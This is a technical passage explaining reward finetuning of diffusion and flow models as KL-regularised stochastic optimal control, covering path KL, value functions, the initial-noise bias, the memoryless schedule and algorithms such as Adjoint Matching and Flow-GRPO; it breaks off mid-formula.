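The penalty is now the path KL, a divergence between trajectories, where the earlier objective J used a divergence between finished samples. Developers can compute the path KL, because each sampling step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. From the same state x, the two samplers draw the next state with the same variance σ²h and with means that differ by hu. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance:

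|hu|² / (2σ²h) = h|u|²/(2σ²)

The path KL is the sum of these per-step KL terms, averaged over trajectories from the finetuned sampler, plus the divergence between the two initial distributions. For example, a constant push of u = 2 with σ = 1 adds 0.04 nats in each step of length 0.02, or 2 nats over fifty steps.

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2024) derive this sum for a standard discrete-time diffusion model in *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*. The control is the finetuned model's score, and the penalty at each step is a constant times the squared difference between that score and the pretrained one. Computing the penalty therefore requires only the outputs of the two networks at the same points. They also allow a separate weight for each step, but the total penalty is a multiple of the path KL only if all the weights are equal.

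Girsanov's theorem extends the calculation to continuous time. Any trajectory of the finetuned sampler could also have come from the pretrained sampler, but only with different random jitter, since the jitter would have had to supply the push that came from the control. The theorem turns this difference in jitter into a ratio between the probabilities of the trajectory under P and under Q. For a fixed start, the logarithm of the ratio is

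∫ (u/σ) · dw + ∫ |u|²/(2σ²) dt

The first integral averages to zero over trajectories from P, because the jitter at each moment is independent of the control chosen just before it. The average of the second is the path KL:

KL(P||Q) = E_P ∫₀ᵀ |u(t, x_t)|²/(2σ²(t)) dt

If the initial distribution can change, the path KL gains a term KL(ν||ν_ini), so the objective also subtracts α times that term. Tang states the conditions under which the first integral averages to zero. Novikov's condition is sufficient. It requires the average of exp(∫|u|²/(2σ²) dt) to be finite, which rules out controls that are very large too often.

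Doubling σ cuts the penalty for the same change in drift to a quarter, and the penalty is infinite when σ = 0. Uehara and colleagues therefore say their method does not suit models that sample without noise, such as a standard flow model. Finetuning also cannot change σ. If it did, the Gaussian distributions of each step before and after finetuning would have different variances, and the divergence between them would stay the same however short the step was. The total over all steps would then grow without limit as the steps became shorter.

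### Path KL and endpoint KL

Replacing the divergence between outputs with a divergence between trajectories could have changed the optimum. To show that it does not, Uehara and colleagues split the path KL by the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P||Q) = KL(P_T||p_data) + E_{x_T from P} [KL(P(· | x_T) || Q(· | x_T))]

Here P_T is the distribution of the finetuned model's outputs. The first term is the endpoint KL, the penalty in J. For each finished sample x_T, the second term measures the divergence between the trajectories that end there under P and those that end there under Q. Since the second term is never negative, the endpoint KL is never larger than the path KL.

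The Brownian sampler shows how the second term can arise. A constant push of u = 2 moves the output distribution from N(0, 1) to N(2, 1), with a path KL of 2 nats. Waiting until the halfway point and then pushing with u = 4 gives the same output distribution, but the path KL is 4 nats. The endpoint KL is 2 nats in both cases. The other 2 nats for the late push come from trajectories that bend in a way the pretrained sampler's trajectories rarely do.

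Reward depends only on the finished sample, so spending anything on the second term gains nothing. The optimal sampler sets it to zero, and what remains is the objective J, whose maximiser is the tilted distribution. Both halves of the solution fit in one formula for the probability of a trajectory τ that ends at x_T:

P*(τ) = Q(τ) exp(r(x_T)/α) / Z

Rejection sampling would also produce this distribution if one ran the pretrained sampler repeatedly and kept or discarded each whole trajectory according to the reward of its last point.

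The argument assumes that one may choose any distribution over trajectories, but a sampler's drift can depend only on the current time and state. Uehara and colleagues acknowledge this and prove separately that such a drift, with the right initial distribution, achieves the optimum. Tang proves the same result under explicit conditions. The initial distribution matters because some noise arrays may lead to high-reward outputs more often than others, so reweighting trajectories also reweights their starting points. If training leaves the initial noise unchanged, the outputs are in general biased away from the tilted distribution.

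The second term is zero, which Uehara and colleagues call the bridge-preserving property. A bridge is the random path to a given endpoint, so for any finished image, the finetuned model's path to it has the same distribution as the pretrained model's. They value the property as a way to keep samples within the support of p_data. But bridges do not determine how often each image occurs, so a model could preserve them all and still produce nearly the same image every time. Any protection the objective offers against exploitation and collapse comes from the endpoint KL, so the previous section's points about the tilted distribution and its weight still apply.

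The split relies on the chain rule, which divergences other than KL generally lack. Tang extends the framework to a wider family, called f-divergences, by changing the reward while keeping the KL penalty on trajectories. Tang leaves open whether penalising trajectories with another f-divergence would give the intended outputs.

### The value function

To act on this solution, the sampler needs to know which way to push a half-finished sample. The value function v_t(x) is the best regularised reward still attainable from state x at time t:

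v_t(x) = max over u of E[ r(x_T) − α ∫ₜᵀ |u|²/(2σ²) ds | x_t = x ]

The identity from the previous section gives its value. There, the maximum of reward minus α times a KL divergence was α log Z, with Z the pretrained average of exp(r/α). The same identity holds for trajectories that start from x at time t, so

exp(v_t(x)/α) = E_data[ exp(r(x_T)/α) | x_t = x ]

where E_data averages over the ways in which the pretrained sampler could complete the sample. The right-hand side contains no control, so the best achievable result of steering follows from how the sampler behaves without steering.

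The value lies between the average reward and the best possible reward of these completions, approaching the average as α grows and the best as α shrinks. For example, suppose one half-finished sample will end with a reward of 0.5, while another has a 1 per cent chance of ending with a reward of 1 and otherwise ends with 0. The first has a value of 0.5 at every α. The second has a value of 0.017 at α = 1 and 0.54 at α = 0.1, so it is worth more than the first at the smaller α. The pretrained sampler would rarely reach the reward of 1, but the control can make that outcome much more likely for a modest penalty. Because the calculation uses the proxy reward, the control steers towards the rare output even if the proxy overrates it.

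The value function also shows what the first attempt with ∇r/α was missing. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories through x at time t gives the distribution of partly denoised samples at the optimum:

P*_t(x) = Q_t(x) exp(v_t(x)/α) / Z

Here Q_t is the corresponding distribution under the pretrained sampler, and Z is the same at every time. Partly denoised samples therefore also follow a tilted distribution, with v_t in place of the reward. At t = T, v_t equals the reward, so the formula reduces to the reward-tilted distribution of the final samples. At t = 0, the formula gives the optimal distribution of the initial noise.

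In principle, one could estimate v_t(x) by running the pretrained sampler from x many times and averaging exp(r/α). The estimate is poor when a few rare runs dominate the average. In a one-dimensional test with barriers, Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, used 100,000 runs from each starting point. Guiding the runs with an approximate solution gave much better estimates with 100 runs per starting point. Finetuning methods instead train a network to supply the control directly.

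### The optimal control

Consider a short step of length h from state x. A push u moves the sample by hu, which raises its value by about hu·∇v_t(x), and it costs hα|u|²/(2σ²). The gain grows in proportion to the push and the cost grows with its square, so the best push is

u*(t, x) = σ²(t) ∇v_t(x) / α

The control points towards states from which the pretrained sampler is more likely to reach high rewards. It is stronger when the sampler is noisy and when α is small. At the final time it equals σ²∇r/α, which, when σ = 1, matches the rule that Uehara and colleagues reject. At earlier times, differentiating the formula for v_t gives a weighted average of reward gradients over the pretrained sampler's completions from x. Each gradient is taken at the finished sample x_T, carried back to x through the sampling steps, and weighted by exp(r(x_T)/α).

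The classical route to these results is a differential equation. Balancing gain against cost over ever shorter steps gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation for the value function:

∂v/∂t + f·∇v + ½σ²Δv + σ²|∇v|²/(2α) = 0, with v_T = r

where Δv is the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate. The squared gradient makes the equation hard to solve. The substitution ψ = exp(v/α) removes it and leaves

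∂ψ/∂t + f·∇ψ + ½σ²Δψ = 0

The Feynman–Kac formula expresses the solution of this linear equation as an average over runs of the pretrained sampler, which gives the formula for exp(v_t/α) above. Kappen shows that the squared terms cancel only if the control cost in each direction is inversely proportional to the noise in that direction. In finetuning, this condition holds automatically because the control cost comes from a KL divergence.

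Another of Kappen's examples bears on diversity. A particle in Brownian motion must pass through one of two narrow slits, at −1 and 1, with time s remaining. When the noise has variance 1 per unit of time, the optimal control is

u = (tanh(x/s) − x)/s

With more than one unit of time left, the optimal control pushes the particle back towards the midpoint between the slits. It pushes the particle towards the nearer slit only in the last unit, because steering there earlier would spend effort on a movement that the noise might have produced anyway. At the exact midpoint the control is zero, and a particle that starts there is equally likely to pass through either slit. Without noise, the optimal control would steer towards one slit from the beginning. Similarly, when two outputs are equally good and equally common, the sampling noise determines which one an optimally controlled generator produces.

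A trained network only approximates u*, and Tang bounds the resulting error. Suppose the initial distribution is exact, σ = 1 and T = 1, and let η² be the control's largest mean squared error at any time, with the mean taken over the optimal sampler's states. Then the probability of any event among the finished samples is within η/2 of its probability under the tilted distribution. If η is 0.1, for example, no probability is off by more than 5 percentage points. The bound is less useful for images, because η² sums the squared errors over hundreds of thousands of coordinates.

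### Two worked examples

Take the standard Brownian motion started at 0 and run for unit time, with the linear reward r(x) = kx. From state x at time t, the pretrained sampler ends at N(x, 1 − t). The average of exp(kx_T/α) over this Gaussian gives

v_t(x) = kx + k²(1 − t)/(2α)

The gradient is k everywhere, so the optimal control is the constant k/α. This control shifts the output without changing its spread, giving the distribution N(k/α, 1) and a mean reward of k²/α. The path KL is half the square of the control, k²/(2α²). This equals the divergence of N(k/α, 1) from N(0, 1), so the path KL is as small as it can be for this output distribution. Subtracting α times the divergence from the mean reward leaves k²/(2α), which equals v_0(0). For k = 1 and α = 0.5, the control is 2, the mean reward is 2, the divergence is 2 nats and the regularised reward is 1.

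In this example the rule with ∇r/α happens to be correct, because the reward gradient is the same at every finished sample. The quadratic reward −(x − 3)²/2 separates the two. For it, the optimal control is

u*(t, x) = (3 − x)/(α + 1 − t)

while the rejected rule uses (3 − x)/α from the start. At α = 0.25 and x = 0, the optimal control begins with a push of 2.4 and the rejected rule with a push of 12. The table compares the results.

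| Sampler | Output mean | Output variance | Mean reward | Endpoint KL | Path KL | Reward − α · path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 1 | −5.00 | 0 | 0 | −5.00 |
| ∇r/α at every step | 2.95 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 4.94 | 9.87 | −2.53 |
| Optimal control | 2.40 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.28 | 3.28 | −1.10 |

The rejected rule achieves slightly more reward than the optimal control, but with three times the path KL, half of which doesn't change the outputs. With a smaller α, the optimal control could reach the same higher reward with less path KL.

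### The relation to classifier guidance

In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance, which steers a diffusion model during sampling without changing its weights. A classifier estimates the probability that a noisy image will belong to a chosen class y, and the sampler adds the gradient of the log-probability to its score. This is a special case of the optimal control. Let the reward r(x_T) be log p(y | x_T), the log-probability of the class given the finished image, and let α = 1. Then exp(r(x_T)) is p(y | x_T), and its average over completions is p(y | x_t), so the value function is log p(y | x_t). The optimal control is σ² times the gradient of this function, which is guidance with a perfect classifier for noisy images.

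For a general reward, Uehara and colleagues describe an approximation that replaces the value with the average reward:

u(t, x) ≈ σ²(t) ∇E_data[r(x_T) | x_t = x] / α

This approximation is attractive because a network can learn the average reward by ordinary regression. It is exact up to a constant if the spread of possible rewards around the average is the same from every x. Tang remarks that its quality is unclear in general, and it can be poor. The half-finished sample with a 1 per cent chance of success has an average reward of 0.01 but a value of 0.54 at α = 0.1, so the approximation ranks it far below the sample with a certain reward of 0.5 when it should rank slightly above. In the Brownian example with the quadratic reward, the average reward has the gradient 3 − x at every time, so the approximation coincides with the rejected rule and has the same overshoot and loss of variance.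 The approximation improves as α grows, because the value approaches the average reward.

### Where the control framing came from

The logarithmic substitution that makes the control equation linear is much older than diffusion models. Kappen traces it to Schrödinger's work in the early days of quantum mechanics and credits Fleming with its first use in control theory. Patil (2025), in *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, credits the first path-integral control method to Itami, who applied it to problems without noise in the early 2000s. In 2005 Kappen showed that the method solves a class of noisy problems without further approximation. The term "path integral" comes from physics, where it means a sum over all possible trajectories. Robotics researchers later used the method to drive small vehicles at speed, simulating many trajectories in parallel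 on graphics processors.

Todorov developed KL control separately, in papers from 2006 and 2009. In KL control, the controller chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and, as *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* describes, is penalised for their KL divergence from the probabilities without control. Patil reports that Theodorou and Todorov connected the two lines of work in 2012 using Girsanov's theorem. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also relate the framework to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which they credit to Todorov and to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). That method uses the entropy bonus described earlier instead of a KL penalty against a pretrained model.

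Path-integral methods are optimal only when the control equation can be made linear, which Patil considers an unresolved limitation. This restricts their use in robotics, where the physical effort of moving an arm need not match the noise in its joints. The finetuning problem is defined in a way that ensures the equation can be made linear.

Researchers were finetuning diffusion models with KL penalties before they applied the continuous-time theory to the problem. Han and colleagues credit Fan and colleagues (2023) with studying a KL penalty as a remedy for overoptimisation in a reinforcement-learning setting. Uehara and colleagues published the entropy-regularised control formulation in February 2024, and Tang's rigorous treatment followed in March. Uehara and colleagues cite earlier uses of stochastic control to generate samples, although Tang describes their work as the first. One earlier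 example is the path integral sampler of Zhang and Chen (2021), which samples from a distribution whose density is known up to a constant. That sampler often has to start every trajectory from a single fixed point. A pretrained diffusion model starts from random noise, so Uehara and colleagues had to optimise the initial distribution as well as the control.

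## The bias introduced by the initial noise, and its remedies

The optimal sampler of the previous section changes both the drift and the distribution of the initial noise. A simpler method draws x_0 from the original Gaussian ν_ini and trains only the control u. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call the resulting departure from the tilted distribution the initial value function bias.

### Why a fixed start misses the tilted distribution

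If the distribution of x_0 cannot change, the objective splits into a separate problem for each start. Among the trajectories from x_0, the optimum multiplies each probability by exp(r(x_T)/α) and divides by the average of that factor, which is exp(v_0(x_0)/α). Each start also keeps its original probability, so the start and end points have the joint distribution

P(x_0, x_T) = Q(x_0, x_T) exp((r(x_T) − v_0(x_0))/α)

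The correct solution divides by the constant Z instead of exp(v_0(x_0)/α). A start that tends to lead to high rewards has a high v_0, so dividing by exp(v_0/α) removes the extra probability it should receive. The control can make the better outputs from a given start more likely, but it cannot change how often each start is drawn.

The fixed-start objective treats the initial noise like a text prompt and leaves its distribution unchanged. Developers want this for prompts, since they aim to improve the images for each prompt without changing how often people use it. But the restriction has no purpose for noise, because it doesn't matter which noise array produces a good image. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that language models avoid the problem because they have no initial noise variable.

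The extreme case is a deterministic sampler, where each starting point x_0 leads to exactly one output x_T. Then v_0(x_0) equals r(x_T), the exponent is zero, and P equals Q. The exact solution is therefore the pretrained model for any reward, however small α is. Flow models usually sample this way, as do many diffusion models.

### A correlated Gaussian example

Suppose that the start and the end are both standard Gaussian, with correlation ρ, and that the reward is kx. The tilted distribution is N(k/α, 1). From a given start, the pretrained sampler ends at N(ρx_0, 1 − ρ²), and multiplying this density by exp(kx/α) moves its mean by (1 − ρ²)k/α. Averaging over the unchanged starts gives

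N((1 − ρ²)k/α, 1)

For ρ = 0.8 and k/α = 2, the mean moves by 0.72 instead of 2. The path KL is 0.72 nats but the endpoint KL is only 0.26 nats, so nearly two-thirds of the penalty comes from changes that do not appear in the outputs.

The value function at the start is v_0(x_0) = ρkx_0 plus a constant, so the optimal initial distribution is N(ρk/α, 1), with mean 1.6. Drawing x_0 from this distribution adds 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 to the mean of the output, raising it from 0.72 to 2.

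With this linear reward, one could also correct the mean by lowering α to 36 per cent of its value. With the quadratic reward −(x − 3)²/2, the same change corrects the mean but makes the variance too small. At α = 0.25, the tilted distribution has mean 2.4 and variance 0.2, while the fixed-start optimum with ρ = 0.8 has mean 1.77 and variance 0.255. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, prove that for Gaussian data and quadratic rewards in general, the bias leaves the mean short of its target and the variance too large. Lowering α to 0.09 brings the mean to 2.4, but the variance drops to 0.098, about half of what it should be. A developer who compensates for the bias by weakening the penalty can therefore reach the intended reward region with less diversity than the objective allows.

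### Learning the initial distribution

Uehara and colleagues remove the bias by learning the optimal initial distribution, ν_ini(x) exp(v_0(x)/α)/Z. Their algorithm, ELEGANT, generates the initial noise with a second controlled process, placed before the first on an added time interval from −T to 0. A network that outputs the mean of a new Gaussian would be enough in the example above, but the initial points that lead to high rewards may form several separate clusters, which one Gaussian would represent badly.

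The added process begins at a single fixed point x_fix and follows dx = σ̃(t) dw, with σ̃ chosen so that x_0 has the original distribution ν_ini. Standard Brownian motion from the origin for one unit of time, for instance, produces a standard Gaussian. Training then adds a drift q and maximises

E[v_0(x_0) − α ∫ |q|²/(2σ̃²) dt]

with the integral running from −T to 0. This is the same kind of control problem as before, with v_0 as the reward. Its own start is a single point, so it has no initial distribution left to correct. Uehara and colleagues prove that the optimal q gives x_0 the required distribution. In the Gaussian example, q is a constant push of 1.6.

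ELEGANT first estimates v_0 from runs of the pretrained sampler, then trains q with that estimate as the reward, and finally trains u on starting points drawn from the learned distribution. Sampling then requires running both processes in sequence. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that this shifts the work to another generative problem and requires an auxiliary model.

The first step is the most delicate. In principle, one can regress exp(r(x_T)/α) on x_0 and take α times the logarithm of the result. In the DNA experiment with α = 0.005, a sample with the pretrained model's mean reward of 0.45 already gives exp(90), or about 10³⁹, which is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. For small α, Uehara and colleagues recommend regressing the reward itself on x_0. To justify this, they write the reward as a predictable part plus noise, r(x_T) = g(x_0) + ε, so that

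v_0(x_0) = g(x_0) + α log E[exp(ε/α) | x_0]

If ε has the same distribution for every start, the last term is a constant and cancels when the initial distribution is normalised. Ordinary regression, which estimates g, is then sufficient.

The assumption holds exactly in the Gaussian example with reward kx, but it can fail badly. Suppose one start always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 0.5, so the shortcut leaves their relative frequency unchanged. At α = 0.1, the correct solution multiplies the frequency of the second start relative to the first by 74, because the control can steer the second to the reward of 1. The error grows as α shrinks, and Uehara and colleagues recommend the shortcut for small α.

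### The memoryless noise schedule

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues leave the initial distribution alone and change the sampling noise, so that the finished sample no longer depends on the start. They call such a sampler memoryless. For a flow model that mixes data and noise in proportions t and 1 − t, with T = 1, their memoryless noise schedule is

σ²(t) = 2(1 − t)/t

The noise schedule σ starts at infinity and falls to zero. For a general mixture with proportion a(t) of data and b(t) of noise, σ² = 2b(a′b/a − b′), where a prime denotes the rate of change.

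The proof that this removes the bias takes two lines. If x_0 and x_T are independent under the pretrained sampler, then the average of exp(r(x_T)/α) is the same from every start, so exp(v_0(x_0)/α) = Z. The joint distribution becomes

P(x_0, x_T) = ν_ini(x_0) p_data(x_T) exp(r(x_T)/α)/Z

and its second part is the tilted distribution. No start is better than another, so the optimal initial distribution is the original one.

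The schedule also makes the sampler an exact reversal of the process that turns data into noise, as Beyler and Bach (2026) point out in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*. With other noise levels, the sampler matches that process's distribution at each individual time, but not its joint distribution across times. When the noising process has run to the end, the resulting noise is independent of the original sample, so in the exact reversal the generated sample is independent of the initial noise.

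Some older samplers were already close to memoryless. The diffusion sampler with drift ½x + ∇ log q and σ = 1 reverses a decay process of length T. For standard Gaussian data, the correlation between its start and end is exp(−T/2), which is about 0.007 at T = 10, so a learned initial distribution would barely differ from the original. The bias matters for samplers that use little noise, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe as the common choice today.

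### Removing the noise after finetuning

The very large noise is needed only during finetuning. For the mixture in proportions t and 1 − t, the pretrained sampler with any noise level σ has the drift

f(t, x) = x/t + (σ²/2 + (1 − t)/t) ∇ log Q_t(x)

where Q_t is the distribution of partly denoised samples. Finetuning adds the control σ²∇v_t(x)/α. Under the memoryless schedule, both σ² and the bracket equal 2(1 − t)/t, so the finetuned drift is

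x/t + (2(1 − t)/t) (∇ log Q_t(x) + ∇v_t(x)/α)

The last bracket is the score of Q_t exp(v_t/α), the distribution of partly denoised samples at the optimum. The finetuned drift therefore has the same form as the pretrained one, but with this new score. This makes the finetuned model an ordinary flow model of the tilted distribution, so it can run without noise. Setting σ = 0 in the formula for f, with the new score, gives a deterministic sampler with the same output distribution.

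At any other noise level, σ² and the bracket differ. The network's output then no longer matches the true score of the finetuned distribution, and changing the noise level during sampling changes the distribution of generated samples. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within this family of samplers, only the memoryless schedule lets users choose the noise level freely after finetuning. This extends the control method to flow models, which Uehara and colleagues had excluded.

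### Doubts about the schedule in practice

A computer cannot use an infinite noise level, and the values just after it also cause problems. With fifty equal steps, the second step begins at t = 0.02, where σ² is 98. For standard Gaussian data, this step multiplies the current array by −0.04 and adds fresh noise with variance 1.96, so the resulting variance is at least 1.96 when it should be 0.92. Later steps reduce the excess, but the network still trains on arrays that are far too noisy.

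One response is to keep the schedule and adjust the training loss. Beyler and Bach found that training became unstable because the Adjoint Matching loss contains both σ and 1/σ, and σ is infinite at one end of the schedule and 1/σ at the other. They multiply the loss at time t by 2t(1 − t), which cancels both infinities and leaves the optimum unchanged.

Tauberschmidt, Fellenz and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems*, reduce the noise itself. They finetune models of physical fields, such as fluid pressure, to satisfy known equations, and they found that large noise could push trajectories away from realistic fields. Their schedule multiplies the memoryless σ² by 1 − κ, with κ between 0 and 1. The reduced schedule is still infinite at t = 0, and they prove it is still memoryless. The exact optimum is therefore unbiased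 if the finetuned model samples with the same reduced noise.

However, they generate their reported samples without noise, and the theorem of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues does not allow this for κ > 0. The Gaussian example gives the size of the error. For standard Gaussian data and reward kx, switching off the noise after exact finetuning moves the mean by

(2/(2 − κ)) · k/α

At κ = 0.1 the overshoot is 5 per cent, and at κ = 0.5 it is 33 per cent. *Precise* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for flow models, uses a schedule of the same shape as the memoryless one, but with a multiplier of 0.7 instead of √2. Its noise variance is therefore about a quarter of the memoryless variance, and the same formula gives an overshoot of 61 per cent. A small reduction in noise seems reasonable for the sake of stability, but with a large one the noise should be kept when sampling.

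Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object to the schedule more broadly in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*. It requires clipping near t = 0 and smaller steps, and they argue that it wastes exploration on very noisy states, which carry little information about the reward. One of their alternatives adapts Adjoint Matching to any noise schedule, but with a finite noise level the initial bias returns and the conversion to noiseless sampling is no longer exact.

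The returning bias may be small. For standard Gaussian data and a constant σ, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give a squared correlation of exp(−πσ²/2) between the initial noise and the final sample. The example with ρ = 0.8 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.53. Raising σ to 1 moves the mean by 1.58 of the required 2, and σ = 2 moves it by 1.996. But as σ rises, the correlation falls more slowly in directions where the data vary widely. With a standard deviation of 5, σ = 2 achieves only 72 per cent of the correct shift. In natural images, coarse features such as outlines vary most, so they should retain the most bias.

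Dandapanthula and Boffi add that the bias can partly offset other errors. Methods that steer a model during sampling often estimate the value function from a few simulated completions, which moves the mean too far and shrinks the variance. An initial bias that holds the mean back and increases the variance counteracts both effects, though no schedule used in practice makes the bias and the estimation error cancel exactly.

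The second alternative from Guo and colleagues removes the noise. The control is added directly to the velocity, and the penalty is a function of the control's size, such as (α/2)∫|u|² dt. This penalty is finite without noise, so finetuning does change the model, but the penalty is no longer a KL divergence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not the tilted distribution.

The quadratic example shows how much this can reduce diversity. A noiseless control moves every sample the same fraction of the way to the peak at 3. To bring the mean to 2.4, it moves each one four-fifths of the way, which reduces the variance to 0.04, compared with 0.2 for the tilted distribution with the same mean. The new penalty also measures only the effort of moving a sample, not how rare the destination is under the pretrained model. Beyler and Bach warn that a related penalty, on the squared distance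 moved, can let samples move away from the data. For example, when the reward is the brightness of handwritten digits, the black background turns grey.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless found that a deterministic version of their method kept more diversity, but gained less reward, than two methods that follow the reward gradient directly. They finetuned FLUX.2-Klein, a text-to-image flow model, on HPSv2, a learned score of human preference. The deterministic version, which applied the control in the last three steps, raised the score from 0.290 to 0.422, while LPIPS diversity fell from 0.505 to 0.454. DRaFT reached a score of 0.458 with a diversity of 0.401, and ReFL, which differentiates through one late step, reached 0.466 with 0.431. Neither DRaFT nor ReFL has a KL penalty, so the comparison does not test what the memoryless schedule would have achieved.

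A more direct test used SiT, a smaller image generator, with and without sampling noise. When training covered all fifty steps, the deterministic version reached a preference score of 0.290 and the noisy version 0.279. When training covered only the last ten, the scores were 0.316 and 0.319. Update times were almost identical in both comparisons. The saving Guo and colleagues report for FLUX.2-Klein, from 345 seconds per update to 32, came from restricting the computation to the final step.

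## Training algorithms and what their penalties measure

The control problem defines an optimum, which a developer has to approximate with a neural network and a limited number of samples. The choice of algorithm depends first on whether the reward has a gradient, which a neural network provides but a file size does not. The algorithms also use different penalties, and some that are called KL regularisation are not the KL divergence in the control objective.

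### Differentiating through the whole simulation

ELEGANT solves its control problems by direct differentiation. Uehara and colleagues add one number, y, to the state of the sampler and let it accumulate the cost of control:

x_{t+h} = x_t + h (f + u) + σ√h z

y_{t+h} = y_t + h α|u|²/(2σ²), with y_0 = 0

At the end of the run, the loss is y_T − r(x_T), averaged over a batch. (The signs printed in the paper's algorithm section would add the cost to the reward, but its objective subtracts it.) Automatic differentiation carries the gradient back through every step to the weights of u. Because y is part of the simulation, this gradient includes the direct cost of a push and its effect on later states, and therefore on later costs.

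The procedure needs a differentiable reward and a lot of memory. For images, Uehara and colleagues backpropagate through all fifty steps on four A100 GPUs, using the same low-rank weight updates and recomputation as DRaFT and AlignProp. With α set to zero and the initial noise unchanged, ELEGANT essentially becomes one of those two methods.

The solver can only find the best control its network can express. In the earlier Brownian sampler example, with reward −(x − 3)²/2 and α = 0.25, a network that can output only a constant control c has an average gradient of (3 − c) − αc, which is zero at c = 2.4. The mean is then correct, but the variance stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.2, and the regularised reward is −1.40 instead of −1.10.

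### Adjoint Matching

Control theorists use the term adjoint state for the gradient of the eventual outcome with respect to an earlier state. ELEGANT's solver computes it implicitly, by differentiating the stored simulation. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that methods of this kind can be unstable, because they apply gradient descent to a highly non-convex problem. Adjoint Matching turns the problem into a regression. Each update has three stages:

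1. Simulate a batch of trajectories from the current model under the memoryless noise schedule, without recording anything for differentiation.
2. For each trajectory, start from g_T = ∇r(x_T) and carry this vector backwards by g_{t−h} = g_t + h (∇f)ᵀ g_t, where ∇f is the matrix of derivatives of the pretrained drift at x_t.
3. Adjust the weights of u to reduce the sum over steps of |u(t, x_t)/σ − σ g_t/α|², holding the states and the vectors g_t fixed.

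The second stage requires one backward pass through the pretrained network per step, to compute gradients only with respect to the network's input. In the third stage, each step contributes its own weight gradient, so training does not require holding the whole chain in memory.

Earlier regression methods tried to fit the optimal control directly. That control is an average over trajectories of the optimal sampler, which is unavailable until training ends. These methods therefore used importance weights to make trajectories from the current sampler stand in for optimal ones, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues explain that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with dimension. Adjoint Matching drops the weights and regresses on the gradient of the outcome under the current control. This target is wrong until training ends, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the optimal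 control matches its own target.

The vector g_t is a simplified, or "lean", adjoint. The full adjoint a_t also accounts for the dependence of future pushes on the current state, which adds a term

(∇u)ᵀ (a_t − αu/σ²)

to the backward equation. At the optimum a_t averages αu/σ², so the extra term averages zero and contributes only noise. Omitting it also saves the cost of differentiating the control. We can also reach the lean version from the gradient of the value function, an average of reward gradients weighted by exp(r(x_T)/α). Under the optimal sampler, high-reward trajectories already occur more often by exactly that factor, so a plain average suffices.

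In the Brownian example f = 0, so g_t is 3 − x_T at every step. In the first round, which starts from the pretrained model, the target at x is (3 − x)/α. This is the earlier overshooting rule, which adds ∇r/α throughout. If each round refitted the control completely, the initial push would be 12, 0.22, 4.5 and 1.7 in the first four rounds before settling at the optimal 2.4. In practice a developer takes one gradient step per batch, which damps these swings.

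A flow model's network outputs a velocity v. Under the memoryless schedule, the control u equals 2(v − v_pre), where v_pre is the pretrained model's velocity, so training needs no separate network for u. Passaro and colleagues describe a 2026 variant by Shin and colleagues that reduces computation further by using a linear base drift, for which the adjoint has an explicit formula.

### Policy gradients with a penalty

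When the reward has no gradient, developers return to the policy gradient, to which DPOK (Fan et al., 2023) adds the KL penalty. In Uehara and colleagues' formulation, each update raises the probability of steps that led to high rewards, clips the change, and separately differentiates the penalty, α|u|²/(2σ²), at the states in the batch.

DPOK's penalty is the path KL, but its update uses only part of the penalty's gradient. The update treats the visited states as fixed, so it ignores how a push changes the pushes needed later. Early pushes towards a high-reward region reduce the later ones, and because the update omits this benefit, the model learns to push too little. In the Brownian example with α = 0.25, ignoring clipping, the update settles at the control (3 − x)/(α + 2(1 − t)). The initial push is 1.33 instead of 2.4, and the outputs have mean 2.0 and variance 0.27, compared with 2.4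 and 0.20 for the tilted distribution.

Uehara and colleagues built a baseline, PPO + KL, by including the penalty in the reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the clipped policy gradient method used in the better-performing variant of DDPO. They chose this form because DDPO seemed to outperform DPOK even without a penalty. Their published update applies a single penalty term to each step. An exact gradient would weight each step by the reward minus all later penalties and add the derivative of the step's own penalty. The same α may therefore restrain PPO + KL and ELEGANT to different degrees, which complicates comparison of their divergences.

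Flow-GRPO extends policy gradients to flow models. The steps of a deterministic sampler have no probabilities to adjust, so Flow-GRPO samples with added noise. It generates a group of images for each prompt and replaces the reward with the advantage

A = (r − group mean)/s

where s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by s makes the weight independent of the reward's units, which solves one of the problems with choosing α. But it also makes the effective weight change during training. Maximising r/s minus β times a divergence is the same as maximising r with weight βs. For a reward of 0 or 1, s is 0.5 when half the images succeed and about 0.1 when 99 per cent do. The regularisation therefore weakens fivefold as real improvements run out.

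### Training on finished samples

Policy gradients on individual steps are slow because every update must revisit the sampling trajectory. Passaro and colleagues review a faster family of methods that treats the finished sample as a single action. The sample's log-probability is unavailable, so these methods substitute the negative of its flow-matching loss, computed with fresh noise at a random time. With suitable time weights, this substitute is, up to a constant, an evidence lower bound (ELBO) on the log-probability.

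In effect, the network trains on its own images by the pretraining method, with each image weighted by its advantage. Training on an image with a negative advantage makes the network less likely to generate similar images. Any sampler can generate the training images, including one without noise, and trajectories don't have to be stored. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution gives a biased estimate of the policy gradient, although it works well in practice.

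The method they build on, RAM (Reinforce Adjoint Matching, by Bergmeister and colleagues, 2026), moves the velocity at a noised sample towards

v + β(v_pre − v) + cA(v_line − v_old)

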